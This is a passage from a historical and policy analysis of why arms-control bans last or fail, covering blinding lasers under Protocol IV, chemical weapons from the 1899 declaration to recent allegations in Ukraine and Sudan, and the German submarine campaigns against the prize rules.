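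The comparison is weakened by the fact that the 1868 rule was much broader than its purpose. A ban limited to shooting at people might have survived the arrival of aircraft unchanged. Poor drafting and rising military value both contributed to the change, but the drafting caused no trouble for almost fifty years, until armies found a use for the weapon.

### Lasers that could blind

Armies had used lasers since the 1960s to measure distances and later to guide bombs and missiles. The eye focuses light of about 400 to 1,400 nanometres on the retina, and a strong enough beam can destroy the retina in a fraction of a second. Many range-finders work in this band, so an ordinary military laser may blind somebody by accident. Binoculars make the injury more likely because they gather more of the beam.

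From the mid-1970s American companies also developed lasers as weapons. *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996) describes the vehicle-mounted Stingray and the portable Dazer, Cobra and Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS). Peters was a consultant for Human Rights Watch, which campaigned for the ban, and she attended the negotiations on its behalf. Military studies in the early 1980s supported the programme, and one description called the weapons "highly effective force multipliers". By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million by 1995 without fully fielding any system. It sent two Stingrays to the Gulf War in 1991 and later dismantled them.

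China's state-owned company Norinco also offered a blinding laser, the tripod-mounted ZM-87, at an arms fair in 1995. Norinco advertised that it could "injure or dizzy" eyes. American officials thought the company was aiming at buyers in hostile developing countries.

The American programme ended abruptly. On 31 August 1995 the army signed a $16.8 million contract for fifty LCMS weapons and twenty-five training versions, the first of about 2,500 planned at a total cost of $275 million. The next day the Defense Department announced that it would not use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. It cancelled the LCMS on 5 October, and about a week later the states reviewing the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted Protocol IV.

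### Why the Pentagon changed its mind

The department's lawyers had not considered the weapons unlawful. In 1988 they had concluded that blinding an enemy soldier with a laser did not cause unnecessary suffering, partly because they judged it more humane than the injuries comparable weapons inflict. By 1995 the opinion of senior officials had changed. Defense Secretary William Perry found few senior officers who thought blinding either useful or appropriate. His deputy under-secretary for policy, Jan Lodal, said that many people felt uncomfortable with such weapons, for which there were "no ascertainable military requirements". Lodal gave both stigma and low military value as reasons, and his remark does not show which mattered more.

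Doubts about the value of blinding lasers are older than the ban, however. At a 1991 ICRC meeting, military experts questioned whether armies would ever issue blinding rifles widely. The rifles would be heavier and more expensive and would need batteries and extra training. A soldier would have to hit the eyes of someone running towards him, and the weapon would be useless against men running away. Peters adds that an operator may not be able to tell whether he has hit anyone, whereas a gunner usually can.

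These judgements meet the standard set at the start of the report, because experts made them before any ban could have affected their opinion. They also show that experts valued blinding lasers less than the enthusiastic studies of the early 1980s had. Peters thinks that improvements in long-range guided weapons since then had left little for a blinding laser to add. But the army had been ready to buy 2,500 LCMS, so part of the American military was evidently not convinced.

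Governments and militaries also feared facing the same weapon. The US Marine Corps warned that marines using binoculars or range-finders against an enemy with lasers risked permanent blindness. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to endanger each other's forces with lasers in peacetime. Even so, American officials reported four incidents between Soviet ships and American aircraft that October and November, one of which damaged a crew member's eyesight. During the 1995 negotiations, Germany told the more reluctant governments to worry less about their soldiers being prosecuted and more about their soldiers being blinded.

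By early 1995 at least 25 governments supported a ban on blinding lasers. The ICRC proposed two rules, one forbidding blinding as a method of warfare and another forbidding the use of laser weapons against eyesight. France, Germany and several other states wanted the broader rule on blinding. Britain and the United States refused it because they feared that enemies would try their soldiers as war criminals for blinding somebody by accident.

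### What Protocol IV allows

The final text follows the American position closely. Article 1 prohibits lasers designed to blind permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions", so a state cannot make such a laser lawful by giving it a second purpose. But the article applies only to the naked eye and to eyes with ordinary glasses or contact lenses, and does not cover lasers that dazzle temporarily. Article 3 excludes blinding that is a side effect of lawful laser use, including use against optical equipment.

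Peters considers the exemption for optical equipment a serious gap. A soldier using an anti-optical laser searches for reflections from lenses and then fires a stronger beam at them. If the lens belongs to binoculars, the beam reaches the user's eye before it damages the glass. She argues that the injury is then the weapon's main effect and cannot count as incidental. Carnahan considers such lasers legitimate weapons against equipment, even though they also injure people. He argues that the eyesight of a sniper or artillery observer is the real threat, and that injuring the eye may be the most discriminating way to stop such a soldier.

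Carnahan's defence of laser weapons shows how closely the ban on blinding lasers follows military value. He distinguishes lasers for defending against aircraft, portable anti-optical lasers, and rifles designed to blind the naked eye. In a US simulation, a position defended by a laser defeated every attacking aircraft, and it still defeated two out of ten after the pilots changed tactics. Anti-optical lasers could slow a tank long enough for other weapons to destroy it. Carnahan found only marginal uses for blinding rifles, such as capturing one person or freeing hostages, and thought they were not essential even for those. Of the three types, Protocol IV bans only the rifles. Carnahan strongly disagreed with the ICRC's view that existing law already forbade blinding, but thought the conference had struck the right balance.

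Dazzlers, the substitute for blinding lasers, remain lawful, but several experts at the ICRC meetings doubted that anyone could build a laser that only dazzled and never blinded. How badly a beam injures an eye depends on distance, exposure and whether the target is using binoculars. Armies could therefore agree to the ban and still keep lasers capable of blinding, provided they did not design them to blind. This made the ban easier to accept, but it also makes violations hard to prove, because the victim's injury does not show what the designer intended.

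American officials nevertheless went further than the text required. The Defense Department cancelled the LCMS even though it had always maintained that the system was meant to find and destroy optical equipment, which would arguably have put it outside Article 1. A Defense Department legal analysis suggested in November 1995 that the protocol forbade only the blinding of soldiers en masse, but Perry rejected this interpretation in 1996. He also said that the department would not spend money on developing weapons it could not use, although the protocol does not prohibit development or production.

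Some officials have since understood the ban as broader than it is. In 2014 the US Navy was preparing to equip the USS *Ponce* with a laser that could burn aircraft and small boats at a cost of 59 cents a shot. The admiral in charge of naval research said that the navy would comply with a ban on "weapons that blind" and would not aim the laser directly at people. Just Security's *Is it Really Better to be Dead than Blind?* points out that neither restriction exists in law. A navy may lawfully kill enemy sailors with a laser, and a lawful laser may blind someone incidentally. The admiral's mistake suggests that the stigma against blinding lasers had spread to uses the ban does not cover, though he may also have been choosing his words for the public.

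The same article objects to the ban itself, arguing that the ICRC treats a blind person's life as hardly worth living and that the law may push armies towards lethal weapons where a less lethal one would do. Peters answers the general argument that blinding is better than killing by noting that rifles kill only about a quarter of the people they hit. About half of all wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, while soldiers blinded by a laser never do. Blindness should therefore be compared with an average wound, and it is usually worse.

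By 2015 the protocol had 104 parties, including many of the larger military powers, and in 2022 Scharre and Lamberth judged that it had held. Campaigners and governments now dispute whether it is a precedent for banning autonomous weapons. It is a limited test of durability, because lasers have become more useful mainly for burning drones, boats and missiles, which the protocol does not restrict, and governments have had less reason to want the blinding lasers it forbids.

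### Value, substitutes and retaliation compared

The table separates the two uses of exploding bullets because the same treaty had different outcomes for each.

| Weapon and use | Military value | Substitute | Fear of retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets in battle | High for Britain in colonial wars, low for most other powers | Heavier pistol bullets, pointed rifle bullets | Present in British advice of 1907, absent in colonial wars | Mostly kept, with growing exceptions |
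| Exploding bullets against people | Low | Ordinary bullets | Little sign of it | Partly kept, and states dispute its scope |
| Exploding bullets against aircraft and vehicles | Low in 1868, high from the First World War | None as effective | Did not restrain either side | Abandoned in the air by 1916, later on the ground |
| Lasers designed to blind the naked eye | Doubtful by 1991 | Guns, dazzlers, anti-optical lasers | Present in US planning | Had held as of 2022 |

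Low marginal military value fits three of these four outcomes well, and the fourth followed a rise in that value. The exploding bullet is the best evidence because its usefulness changed while the law and the type of weapon stayed the same. Fear of retaliation was real in 1907 and 1995, but it explains less. It did not stop either side from using explosive ammunition in the air, and it cannot explain why Britain gave up the dum-dum against enemies who had no comparable weapon.

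That decision is the hardest of the four for the utility account to explain. British officers had seen the bullet work, and their advisers still worried about facing it in 1907, yet the government gave it up even where the law allowed it. Embarrassment was probably a large part of the reason, and better lawful ammunition made the decision easier. Stigma apparently outweighed a local advantage in colonial wars, but it did not outweigh the ability to shoot down enemy aircraft in 1916.

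## Chemical weapons from 1899 to the present

Poison gas is a difficult test for the claim that low military value makes a ban last, because soldiers and scholars have never agreed on how useful gas is. States banned gas shells in 1899 and broke the ban within sixteen years. They banned gas again in 1925, and the main powers barely used their large stocks in the Second World War. Low military value could explain this restraint, but if gas was useful, something else held the armies back.

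### A ban on a weapon nobody had

The Hague conference of 1899 banned expanding bullets and also adopted a declaration on gas, whose parties promised not to use projectiles "the object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases" (NDU Press 2020). No army had such a projectile yet. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. Their low opinion of gas was not based on trials or experience, so it could change as soon as a war gave armies a reason to experiment.

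French police had used tear gas grenades to catch a gang of bank robbers before the First World War, and French soldiers tried them against the Germans in August 1914. The gas drifted away in the open air, and the French gave up on the grenades. In October Germany fired 3,000 shells filled with an irritant at British troops at Neuve-Chapelle, with no effect. The following January it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów, where the gas liquefied in the cold. Scharre and Lamberth think Germany persisted because its commanders wanted a way out of the stalemate and feared that France would field a gas weapon first. American newspapers had falsely reported that France had a poison gas shell.

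On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and released 170 tons of chlorine. The breeze carried the cloud over the French lines, where it killed or injured about 6,000 men and panicked the rest. It also injured many Germans. The infantry behind the cloud were reluctant to walk into it, which is partly why Germany failed to exploit the gap in the French line.

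France and Britain protested that Germany had broken international law. Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles and that its troops had used cylinders. Both points were correct, but Germany had already fired gas shells at least twice. According to Price and Tannenwald, Germany also argued that gas was no crueller than blowing men apart with artillery. A few months later the British released chlorine from cylinders at Loos, and the wind blew some of it back into their own trenches. Both sides were soon firing gas from guns and mortars, which the declaration plainly forbade.

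Like the 400-gramme limit of 1868, the gas declaration was clear but restricted the wrong thing. It covered only one way of delivering gas, so a general could use another. But a better text would probably not have saved the ban, since both sides ignored even the existing one once each expected the other to use gas.

### What gas did in the trenches

By 1918 the armies had developed 21 toxic agents and fired 66 million gas shells. The usual estimate for all the agents released, including from cylinders, is about 124,000 tons. Gas killed around 90,000 people, which Scharre and Lamberth put at less than 1 per cent of the 17 million war dead. That total includes civilians, but gas killed mostly soldiers, so it caused close to 1 per cent of military deaths. Even if shells had caused every gas death, the armies would have fired more than 700 shells for each one.

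Deaths are a poor measure of a weapon's military value, though. Roughly a million people survived gas injuries, so gas killed fewer than one in ten of those it harmed, a much smaller share than rifles did. By the reasoning of 1868, a weapon only has to disable, and mustard gas, which burns the skin and eyes, could put a man out of action for weeks. Gunners also learned to combine gas with ordinary shelling, because soldiers wearing masks see and shoot less well. But armies soon issued better protection, and gas never broke the deadlock. Tanks and new infantry tactics did more to restore movement.

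Experts drew different conclusions from this record. General Amos Fries, who headed the US Chemical Warfare Service, thought civilised nations should not hesitate to use gas. Scharre and Lamberth place him in the minority, but a subcommittee of experts at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22 unanimously recommended treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities and other large groups of civilians. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, overrode them and won agreement to an absolute ban on using gas first.

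The experts gave this advice before a lasting ban could influence it. They evidently thought armies would lose something by giving up gas, though this does not mean they thought it decisive.

### The Geneva Protocol

The Washington treaty never took effect, because France did not ratify it. Its clause on gas became the basis of the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which forbids using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but leaves states free to make and store them. Britain, France and others attached reservations that reduced it, for them, to a promise not to use gas first. The United States signed but did not ratify until 1975. In the Senate debate of the 1920s, David Reed complained that the Protocol would force Americans to shoot and bayonet the "next savage race" they fought, instead of blinding them with gas for an hour or so.

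Price and Tannenwald argue that the bans on gas did not come from a considered judgement about its usefulness. Diplomats at the Washington conference thought they were only reaffirming earlier rules, including a clause of the Versailles Treaty that described gas as already prohibited. That clause rested on the 1899 declaration, which Germany had evaded and both sides had then ignored. The diplomats also thought a new promise would do no harm, because countries could still prepare for gas warfare.

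The public fear behind these promises came partly from chemical companies and chemical warfare departments in Britain and the United States, which exaggerated the danger of future gas attacks to win tariffs and budgets. Opponents of gas repeated their claims, so gas acquired a reputation out of proportion to what it had done in the trenches, even though soldiers can defend themselves against it more easily than against most other modern weapons.

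This history counts against the idea that governments banned gas because they had found it useless. They did think they would give up little by banning it, but this can be true even of a valuable weapon when the rule allows full stocks and retaliation. The Geneva Protocol required so little in peacetime that signing it was almost no evidence of how useful governments thought gas was, and only a war could show that.

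### Restraint in the Second World War

Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States each held tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas during the Second World War. European armies did not use gas against one another in battle, apart from a few isolated incidents involving German and Polish troops that may have been accidental or unauthorised. Historians usually say the armies refrained because each side threatened to retaliate in kind, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armed forces were not ready to use it.

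If the Germans landed, British planners meant to attack the troops on the beaches with explosives, which they thought would be more effective than gas. They reserved gas for ports the Germans had captured, where dockworkers would have no protection.

In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Winston Churchill asked his chiefs of staff for a cold-blooded study of whether gas would shorten the war. He dismissed moral objections, remarking that in the previous war people had thought it equally forbidden to bomb open cities. The planners answered that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate against British cities. Churchill was not convinced but gave way, complaining that he could not fight the parsons and the warriors at the same time.

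The episode is unusually good evidence because the decision-maker had no scruples about gas. He backed down because his officers judged that it would gain little and bring retaliation, and because he expected others to object on moral grounds. The record does not show whether the threat of retaliation or the low value of gas would have been enough on its own.

Leaders' personal aversion to gas explains less of the restraint in the Second World War. Franklin Roosevelt publicly condemned gas in 1943 and promised that the United States would not use it first, which fits the stigma account. But although British gas had injured Hitler in 1918, his government murdered prisoners in gas chambers, so it was not a general horror of poisoning people that kept Germany from using gas on the battlefield.

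The military historian Bret Devereaux doubts that fear of retaliation did much to prevent gas warfare in World War II. In *Collections* (2020), an essay on his blog ACOUP, he notes that the war began with terror bombing and death squads, and that the main powers had escalated as far as they could by 1941. Stalin would hardly have held back gas out of caution or conscience when German troops were near Moscow. Devereaux concludes that no government thought gas could win the war.

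Price and Tannenwald start from the same ferocious fighting and reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Governments bombed cities and sank merchant ships even though they expected retaliation in kind. If governments feared retaliation by gas more, Price and Tannenwald argue, it was because decades of law and condemnation had marked gas as a weapon that an army might choose not to use.

Neither argument rules out a simpler explanation. Governments may have used bombing and submarines despite retaliation because they expected large gains, and held back gas because they expected a smaller gain that retaliation in kind would cancel. In the simple game, gas would then fall in the middle range, where reciprocity works. Scharre and Lamberth similarly think that gas would have made the war more horrible for both sides without helping either.

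Germany's nerve agents complicate this explanation. They were far deadlier than mustard gas, and the Allies had none, so they could not have retaliated with the same weapon. According to most accounts, German experts believed that the Allies had discovered nerve agents too. If so, Germany held back the most valuable chemical weapon of the war because of a mistaken fear of retaliation.

Price and Tannenwald argue that American gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels in the Pacific, and that Japan posed no threat of retaliation. This is their best wartime example, but it is less clear-cut than they suggest. Japan had gas and was using it in China, and until May 1945 an American gas attack might also have led Germany to use gas. The United States considered using gas in its planned invasion of Japan, so its restraint may have been close to ending.

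### Enemies who could not reply

Italy used gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Japan, which had signed the Protocol but not ratified it, used gas against China, which had no chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth describe the amounts as small. Japan nevertheless left so many chemical munitions in China that it is still destroying them, and it has missed four deadlines, according to Chinese officials cited in Global Times' *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026). Those munitions show how widely Japan had prepared for gas warfare, but not how much gas it used. Egypt used chemical weapons during North Yemen's civil war in the 1960s.

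Zach Dorfman, in Carnegie Council's *The Living Legacy of WWI* (2018), describes a pattern in which the weaker a people was, the more likely a state was to use gas on them. The pattern fits several explanations. Weak enemies could not retaliate, and gas was more effective against them because they had few masks. Many Europeans also regarded colonial wars as exempt from the rules of civilised warfare. Italy argued that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation.

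Wars in which a stronger state refrained from using gas on a weaker enemy help to separate these explanations. Price and Tannenwald list the Spanish Civil War, Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. The last two are doubtful examples. Devereaux thinks Soviet forces may have used gas to terrorise Afghan civilians, and American forces in Vietnam used large amounts of tear gas, partly to drive fighters out of tunnels. But France and the United States fought long, costly wars in Indochina, Algeria and Korea without lethal gas, and fear of an enemy's gas can hardly explain their restraint. They must either have thought lethal gas would add little to their firepower or have considered it unacceptable.

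### Why a modern army might not want gas

Devereaux argues that gas has little marginal military value. He compares a ton of gas with a ton of high explosive and concludes that a well-equipped modern army should prefer the explosive.

His first reason is that chemical attacks require large quantities of agent. In 1995 members of a Japanese cult released about five litres of the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, a crowded, enclosed space that no army could count on finding in battle. They killed 12 people and injured about a thousand. An army would need tons of sarin to cause mass casualties in the open. Nerve agents are expensive and spoil quickly. Mustard gas keeps well, but armies need huge amounts of it.

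Protection against chemical weapons is also cheap, whereas no mask or suit will save a soldier from a one-ton bomb. Devereaux puts the price of a modern American gas mask at about $270 and a protective suit at about $200, compared with $700 for a soldier's rifle.

The last reason is that gas can hinder armies that rely on movement. Devereaux uses the political scientist Stephen Biddle's idea of a "modern system" of fighting. Armies that have mastered it stay hidden, move fast and let junior officers make decisions, so that attackers can go around strong defences. Attackers who drench the ground with mustard gas then have to cross it. Armies without the training or equipment for this kind of warfare dig in and fight over trenches and besieged towns, where gas can still help.

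The argument accounts well for the main users of gas since 1945. Iraq turned to gas in its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, after its attempt at a war of movement had failed. It first used gas to stop massed Iranian infantry attacks, and later to open the way for its own offensives. Some Iranian units did not have enough rifles. Scharre and Lamberth write that both countries used gas, though the evidence against Iran is much weaker than the evidence against Iraq. In Syria's civil war, the government's army was short of men and modern guided weapons and relied on long sieges. Its alternative to gas was dropping barrels of explosives and scrap metal from helicopters, so gas could be useful to it without being very effective.

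Devereaux also points out that the United States, Russia and China have refused to give up land mines and cluster munitions but have agreed to destroy their chemical weapons. He takes this as proof that effectiveness decides what states will ban and that morality played no part.

His evidence does not fully support that conclusion. He infers the low value of gas partly from the fact that great powers stopped using it and then scrapped it, which is circular. His comparison of gas with explosives avoids this fault, but it covers the physical harm gas causes and mostly omits its effects on properly protected soldiers.

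Masks and sealed suits may be cheap, but soldiers who wear them see less, tire and overheat sooner, and have more trouble talking to one another. The threat of gas alone is enough to cause these problems. They should be worst for armies that depend on speed and on small units making quick decisions, so casualty counts may understate how useful gas is against modern armies. Gas is less useful to an attacking army, whose own troops may have to wear the same gear.

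A weaker, defending army, such as Iraq's in 1991, would therefore gain the most from slowing the fight. Iraq could not stop the fast, mobile coalition by conventional means, yet it did not use its chemical weapons. Fear of how a nuclear-armed coalition might retaliate explains this restraint better than low military value does, although American officials had in practice ruled out a nuclear reply.

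### Whether the stigma came first

Price and Tannenwald reject the claim that low military usefulness explains the ban on gas. They say that military establishments have often rated gas highly and that the argument over its value has never been settled. This weakens the claim less than they think, because the claim requires only that most armies see little value in gas.

Their stronger argument is that armies in 1939 were unready to use gas because their officers had spent twenty years treating it as a weapon of doubtful legality. Without that stigma, officers might have trained with gas, improved it and come to regard it as ordinary, as they did with bombing. In BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, Price adds that the taboo grew stronger the longer gas went unused, while the public became accustomed to pictures of civilians killed from the air. On this view, the ban partly caused the low opinion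 of gas that American and Soviet planners formed during the Cold War.

Devereaux's history of the Cold War can be read as evidence that either low military utility or stigma limited the role of chemical weapons. Both superpowers built large stocks and spent decades looking for a use for them, without finding one that satisfied their planners. Their continued search suggests that the stigma had not stopped them from considering gas. But the United States treated gas mainly as a step towards nuclear war and never made it a normal part of its tactics, which may reflect the stigma as much as any technical judgement.

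Changes in how governments have justified gas are better evidence of stigma, because they do not depend on how useful gas was. Germany defended gas openly in 1915, and American senators called it humane in the 1920s. Iraq admitted using gas only in the last year of its war with Iran, and even then it claimed to support the general ban and pleaded self-defence. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they saw the matter differently because they lived on a "civilized continent". When rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus in August 2013, both sides denied responsibility, and Price (2013) argued that the denials and the outcry were strengthening the taboo. Price (2013) also observes, in *The World's Red Line*, that the attack moved the United States towards intervention when more than 100,000 earlier casualties had not.

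Governments do not usually deny using a weapon that is merely outdated, so their denials of using gas show that the stigma is real and makes gas riskier to use. But the stigma has limits, because a government that lies about using gas has decided that the military gain is worth the risk of exposure. The stigma seems to have restrained states that had alternatives and cared about their standing, whereas Syria's government had few alternatives and cared little about its standing.

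Price and Devereaux may each be describing half of a cycle. Gas had limited military value in 1918, which made it easier to outlaw than aircraft. Once it was outlawed, armies invested less in it, so its value stayed limited. This cycle would explain why evidence from later decades does not clearly favor either account.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

In 1969 Richard Nixon renounced the first use of chemical weapons by the United States. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, in force since 1997, went much further than the Geneva Protocol. It forbids states to develop, make, store or transfer chemical weapons, and it requires them to destroy their stocks under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The Convention has 193 member states. By 2022 they had destroyed 99 per cent of declared stocks, and the United States destroyed the last of them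 in 2023.

Devereaux notes that a major power that has destroyed its stocks would have to start production from nothing if it wanted gas in the middle of a war. The destruction also suggests that inspection can be easier when a weapon has low military value. A state that no longer expects to fight with gas loses little by letting foreigners into its gas depots, but it would not show them where it keeps weapons its survival depends on.

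Inspectors can verify the destruction only of weapons that states declare or inspectors find. Syria joined the Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, and surrendered its declared stocks, but its forces kept using gas. The United States struck Syria in 2017 and 2018 over chemical attacks. OPCW investigators concluded in 2023 that a Syrian helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine on the town of Douma in April 2018, killing 43 people. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities opened sites to the OPCW. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that the old government had never declared, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

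As with expanding bullets, the law treats police differently from soldiers. The Convention allows police to use tear gas but forbids armies to use it as a method of warfare.

### Tear gas in Ukraine and chlorine in Sudan

Ukraine says that Russian forces have used munitions filled with tear gas and other toxic chemicals more than 14,000 times since 2022. By Ukraine's count, about 3,000 of these incidents left soldiers needing medical attention (Quell, 2026, *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*). The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that CS, a common tear gas, was present at several places on the front, but it does not normally say who used a weapon. In November 2026 Ukraine published an investigation that linked the gas to Russian forces for the first time.

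The investigation covers a single attack on 20 September 2024, when a drone dropped a grenade on a Ukrainian position near the village of Illinka. Two OPCW-designated laboratories confirmed that samples contained CS. UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results* reports that investigators traced the grenade to a Russian state factory that mass-produces such grenades for units at the front. Russia's envoy to the OPCW claimed that the report relies on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). The OPCW has said that Ukraine's handling of the evidence meets its standards, which supports the investigation but is not an OPCW finding of guilt.

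Western intelligence agencies concluded that Russian troops use the gas to drive Ukrainians out of their trenches and then shoot them in the open, according to The Straits Times' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*. Used this way, gas makes explosives and bullets more effective rather than replacing them, as it did when gunners combined gas with ordinary shells in the First World War. Devereaux set non-lethal agents aside, and his ton-for-ton comparison cannot measure this kind of value. A static front made a mild gas useful, and if the Ukrainian findings are right, Russia broke a ban it had agreed to. Neither side is known to have used the most lethal agents on a large scale, so the stronger taboo against them has so far survived.

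The evidence from Sudan is weaker. The United States imposed sanctions in 2025 because it had concluded that the army used chemical weapons against the Rapid Support Forces, the paramilitary group the army has fought since 2023. The US government has not published its evidence. Khaleej Times' *Secret dossier adds to evidence of chemical weapons in Sudan* (2026) describes a Middle Eastern intelligence agency's dossier suggesting that a secret military unit made chlorine bombs over six months in 2024, partly with chlorine from a water treatment plant. The army calls the dossier baseless.

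Former OPCW officials disagree mildly about how much such material proves. In The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026), Gareth Williams says that making the canisters would itself breach the Convention, while Lennie Phillips thinks there is too little information to tell whether anyone used them. Another group of former officials interviewed eight witnesses and found their accounts of exposure to toxic chemicals credible, but could not identify the substance. Two of the witnesses said that about 20 workers at an oil refinery had trouble breathing after a military aircraft flew over and barrel-like objects appeared. Several governments have asked Sudan for clarification through the OPCW. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, said in November 2026 that the answers so far lacked detail.

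Chlorine is a poor way to kill people in the open, especially in a hot country. In allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs*, the chemical weapons researcher Anneleen van der Meer explains that an army may still want it because it spreads panic, exposes people to conventional fire as they flee, and evaporates before anyone can collect samples. Rapid evaporation is an advantage only because gas is illegal. The Chemical Weapons Convention has removed the large stocks of nerve agents and mustard gas, and the remaining users seem to prefer common chemicals that are easy to obtain and whose use they can deny. In the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the British government told the OPCW that the norm is under more pressure than at any time since states signed the Convention.

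### Value, substitutes, retaliation and outcome

The table uses the same four headings as the comparison of bullets and lasers.

| Episode | Military value | Substitute | Fear of retaliation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, 1915–18 | Hoped to be decisive, modest in practice | High explosive, later tanks | Did not restrain either side | Ban on gas shells collapsed |
| European battlefields, 1939–45 | Small against masked troops, larger against civilians | High explosive and incendiary bombs | Strong | Ban almost entirely held |
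| Ethiopia and China, 1935–45 | Raised by the victims' lack of protection | Ordinary bombs and shells | Little or none | Gas used |
| Iran–Iraq war | Considerable for Iraq's static army | Weak, given Iraq's poor performance in mobile warfare | Little at first | Ban broken |
| Syria, 2013–18 | Some, mainly in sieges | Crude barrel bombs | None in kind, some from outside powers | Ban broken before and after Syria joined the Convention |
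| Ukraine since 2022, tear gas | Useful for emptying trenches | Drones and artillery, which gas assists | Little sign of it | Broken, on Ukraine's findings |

Gas has little value for a mobile army facing protected troops and more for a static army facing people without masks, so no single estimate of its value can explain the whole record. The utility account does well when applied to each war separately. It predicts that Iraq and Syria would break the ban and that the great powers would give up their stocks, but it does not easily explain Iraq's restraint in 1991 or Germany's restraint over nerve agents.

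An army's alternatives to gas matter as much as the gas itself. The armies that gave up gas most readily had better ways of achieving the same effects, while those that used it after 1945 mostly did not. Russia is a partial exception, because it has plenty of drones and artillery but, according to Ukraine, uses tear gas to make them more effective.

Fear of retaliation is a more plausible explanation for restraint with chemical weapons than with bullets and lasers. Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union all had gas in the Second World War and held back, while Italy, Japan and Iraq used it on enemies who could not respond in kind. But those enemies also lacked protection, so gas was more effective against them. Nor did fear of retaliation stop the use of gas between 1915 and 1918, once both sides had begun.

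The ban on gas has held between major powers, none of which has used lethal gas on a large scale against another since 1918, and the declared stocks have been destroyed. But it has repeatedly failed to protect people who could not retaliate and whose enemies thought gas would help. Stigma has not prevented these attacks, but it has led governments that use gas to hide it and usually to choose weaker agents than those destroyed under the Convention.

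## Submarines and aerial bombing

The governments that refrained from using gas in the Second World War still sank merchant ships without warning and bombed cities, although most of them had promised to do neither. The rules they had accepted allowed submarines and bombers but required them to spare certain targets. Governments broke both rules within a year of the outbreak of war. If military value determines how long a rule lasts, navies and air forces must have expected to gain a great deal from the forbidden uses. Their planning papers help show whether they did.

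### The prize rules

The prize rules, the law on capturing merchant ships in war, also protected the people on board. The captain of a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship. He could then send it into port with a few of his own sailors in charge, called a prize crew. He could sink it only after making sure everyone on board was safe.

A cruiser could stop and inspect a merchant ship at little risk. *Atlantic U-boat Campaign* (2016), an entry in the online First World War encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, explains why a submarine could not. Its captain had to surface to inspect a ship. He normally had no sailors to spare for a prize crew and no room for captives, so the best he could do was put people into lifeboats near land.

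Submarines of the time were also fragile on the surface and slow under water, according to 1914-1918-online's *Submarines and Submarine Warfare*. Early German boats carried such light guns that an armed merchant ship could outshoot them. A submarine's great advantage was surprise, and a captain who obeyed the prize rules gave it up before he knew whether the ship he was stopping was armed.

Britain made it even more dangerous for submarines to follow the rules. It armed merchant ships, flew neutral flags on some of them and sent out Q-ships, which looked like ordinary freighters but carried hidden guns. The guns mainly threatened submarines that surfaced to comply, so British defences gave captains more reason to break the rules.

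### The 1917 campaign

Germany first abandoned the rules in February 1915, when it declared the waters around Britain and Ireland a war zone. With about thirty submarines (U-boats), it sank roughly two ships a day. On 7 May a U-boat sank the liner *Lusitania*, killing 1,198 people, 128 of them Americans. After another sinking killed three Americans in August, the United States threatened to break off diplomatic relations, and Germany backed down. It tried again in March 1916 with 52 boats, and in two months it sank 143 ships and lost four boats. It backed down again in April after an attack on the *Sussex* injured three Americans and the United States threatened war.

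Britain had little prospect of retaliating in kind, because its blockade was already severely restricting German trade. The United States, a powerful neutral, restrained Germany instead. In the simple game, American anger is part of k, the loss from a breach that does not depend on enemy retaliation. German leaders judged this loss too great in 1915 and 1916.

The chief of the German naval staff thought the balance had changed by December 1916. In *Unrestricted Submarine Warfare*, a secret memorandum to Field Marshal Hindenburg, Holtzendorff (1916) compared a five-month campaign under the prize rules with one that ignored them. He estimated that about 10.75 million tons of shipping supplied Britain.

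| Holtzendorff's forecast | Under the prize rules | Ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| Sinkings per month | 400,000 tons | 600,000 tons |
| Sinkings over five months | 2 million tons | 3 million tons |
| Neutral shipping frightened away | None counted | 1.2 million tons |
| Total loss to Britain | 2 million tons | 4.2 million tons |
| Share of the shipping that supplied Britain | About 18 per cent | About 39 per cent |

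On these figures, breaking the rules would deprive Britain of an extra 2.2 million tons of shipping over five months. Less than half of that would come from sinking more ships. The rest would come from neutral shipowners too frightened to sail, and Holtzendorff considered this panic an indispensable condition of success. He wanted to avoid war with the United States if possible, but expected Britain to ask for peace before American help could matter.

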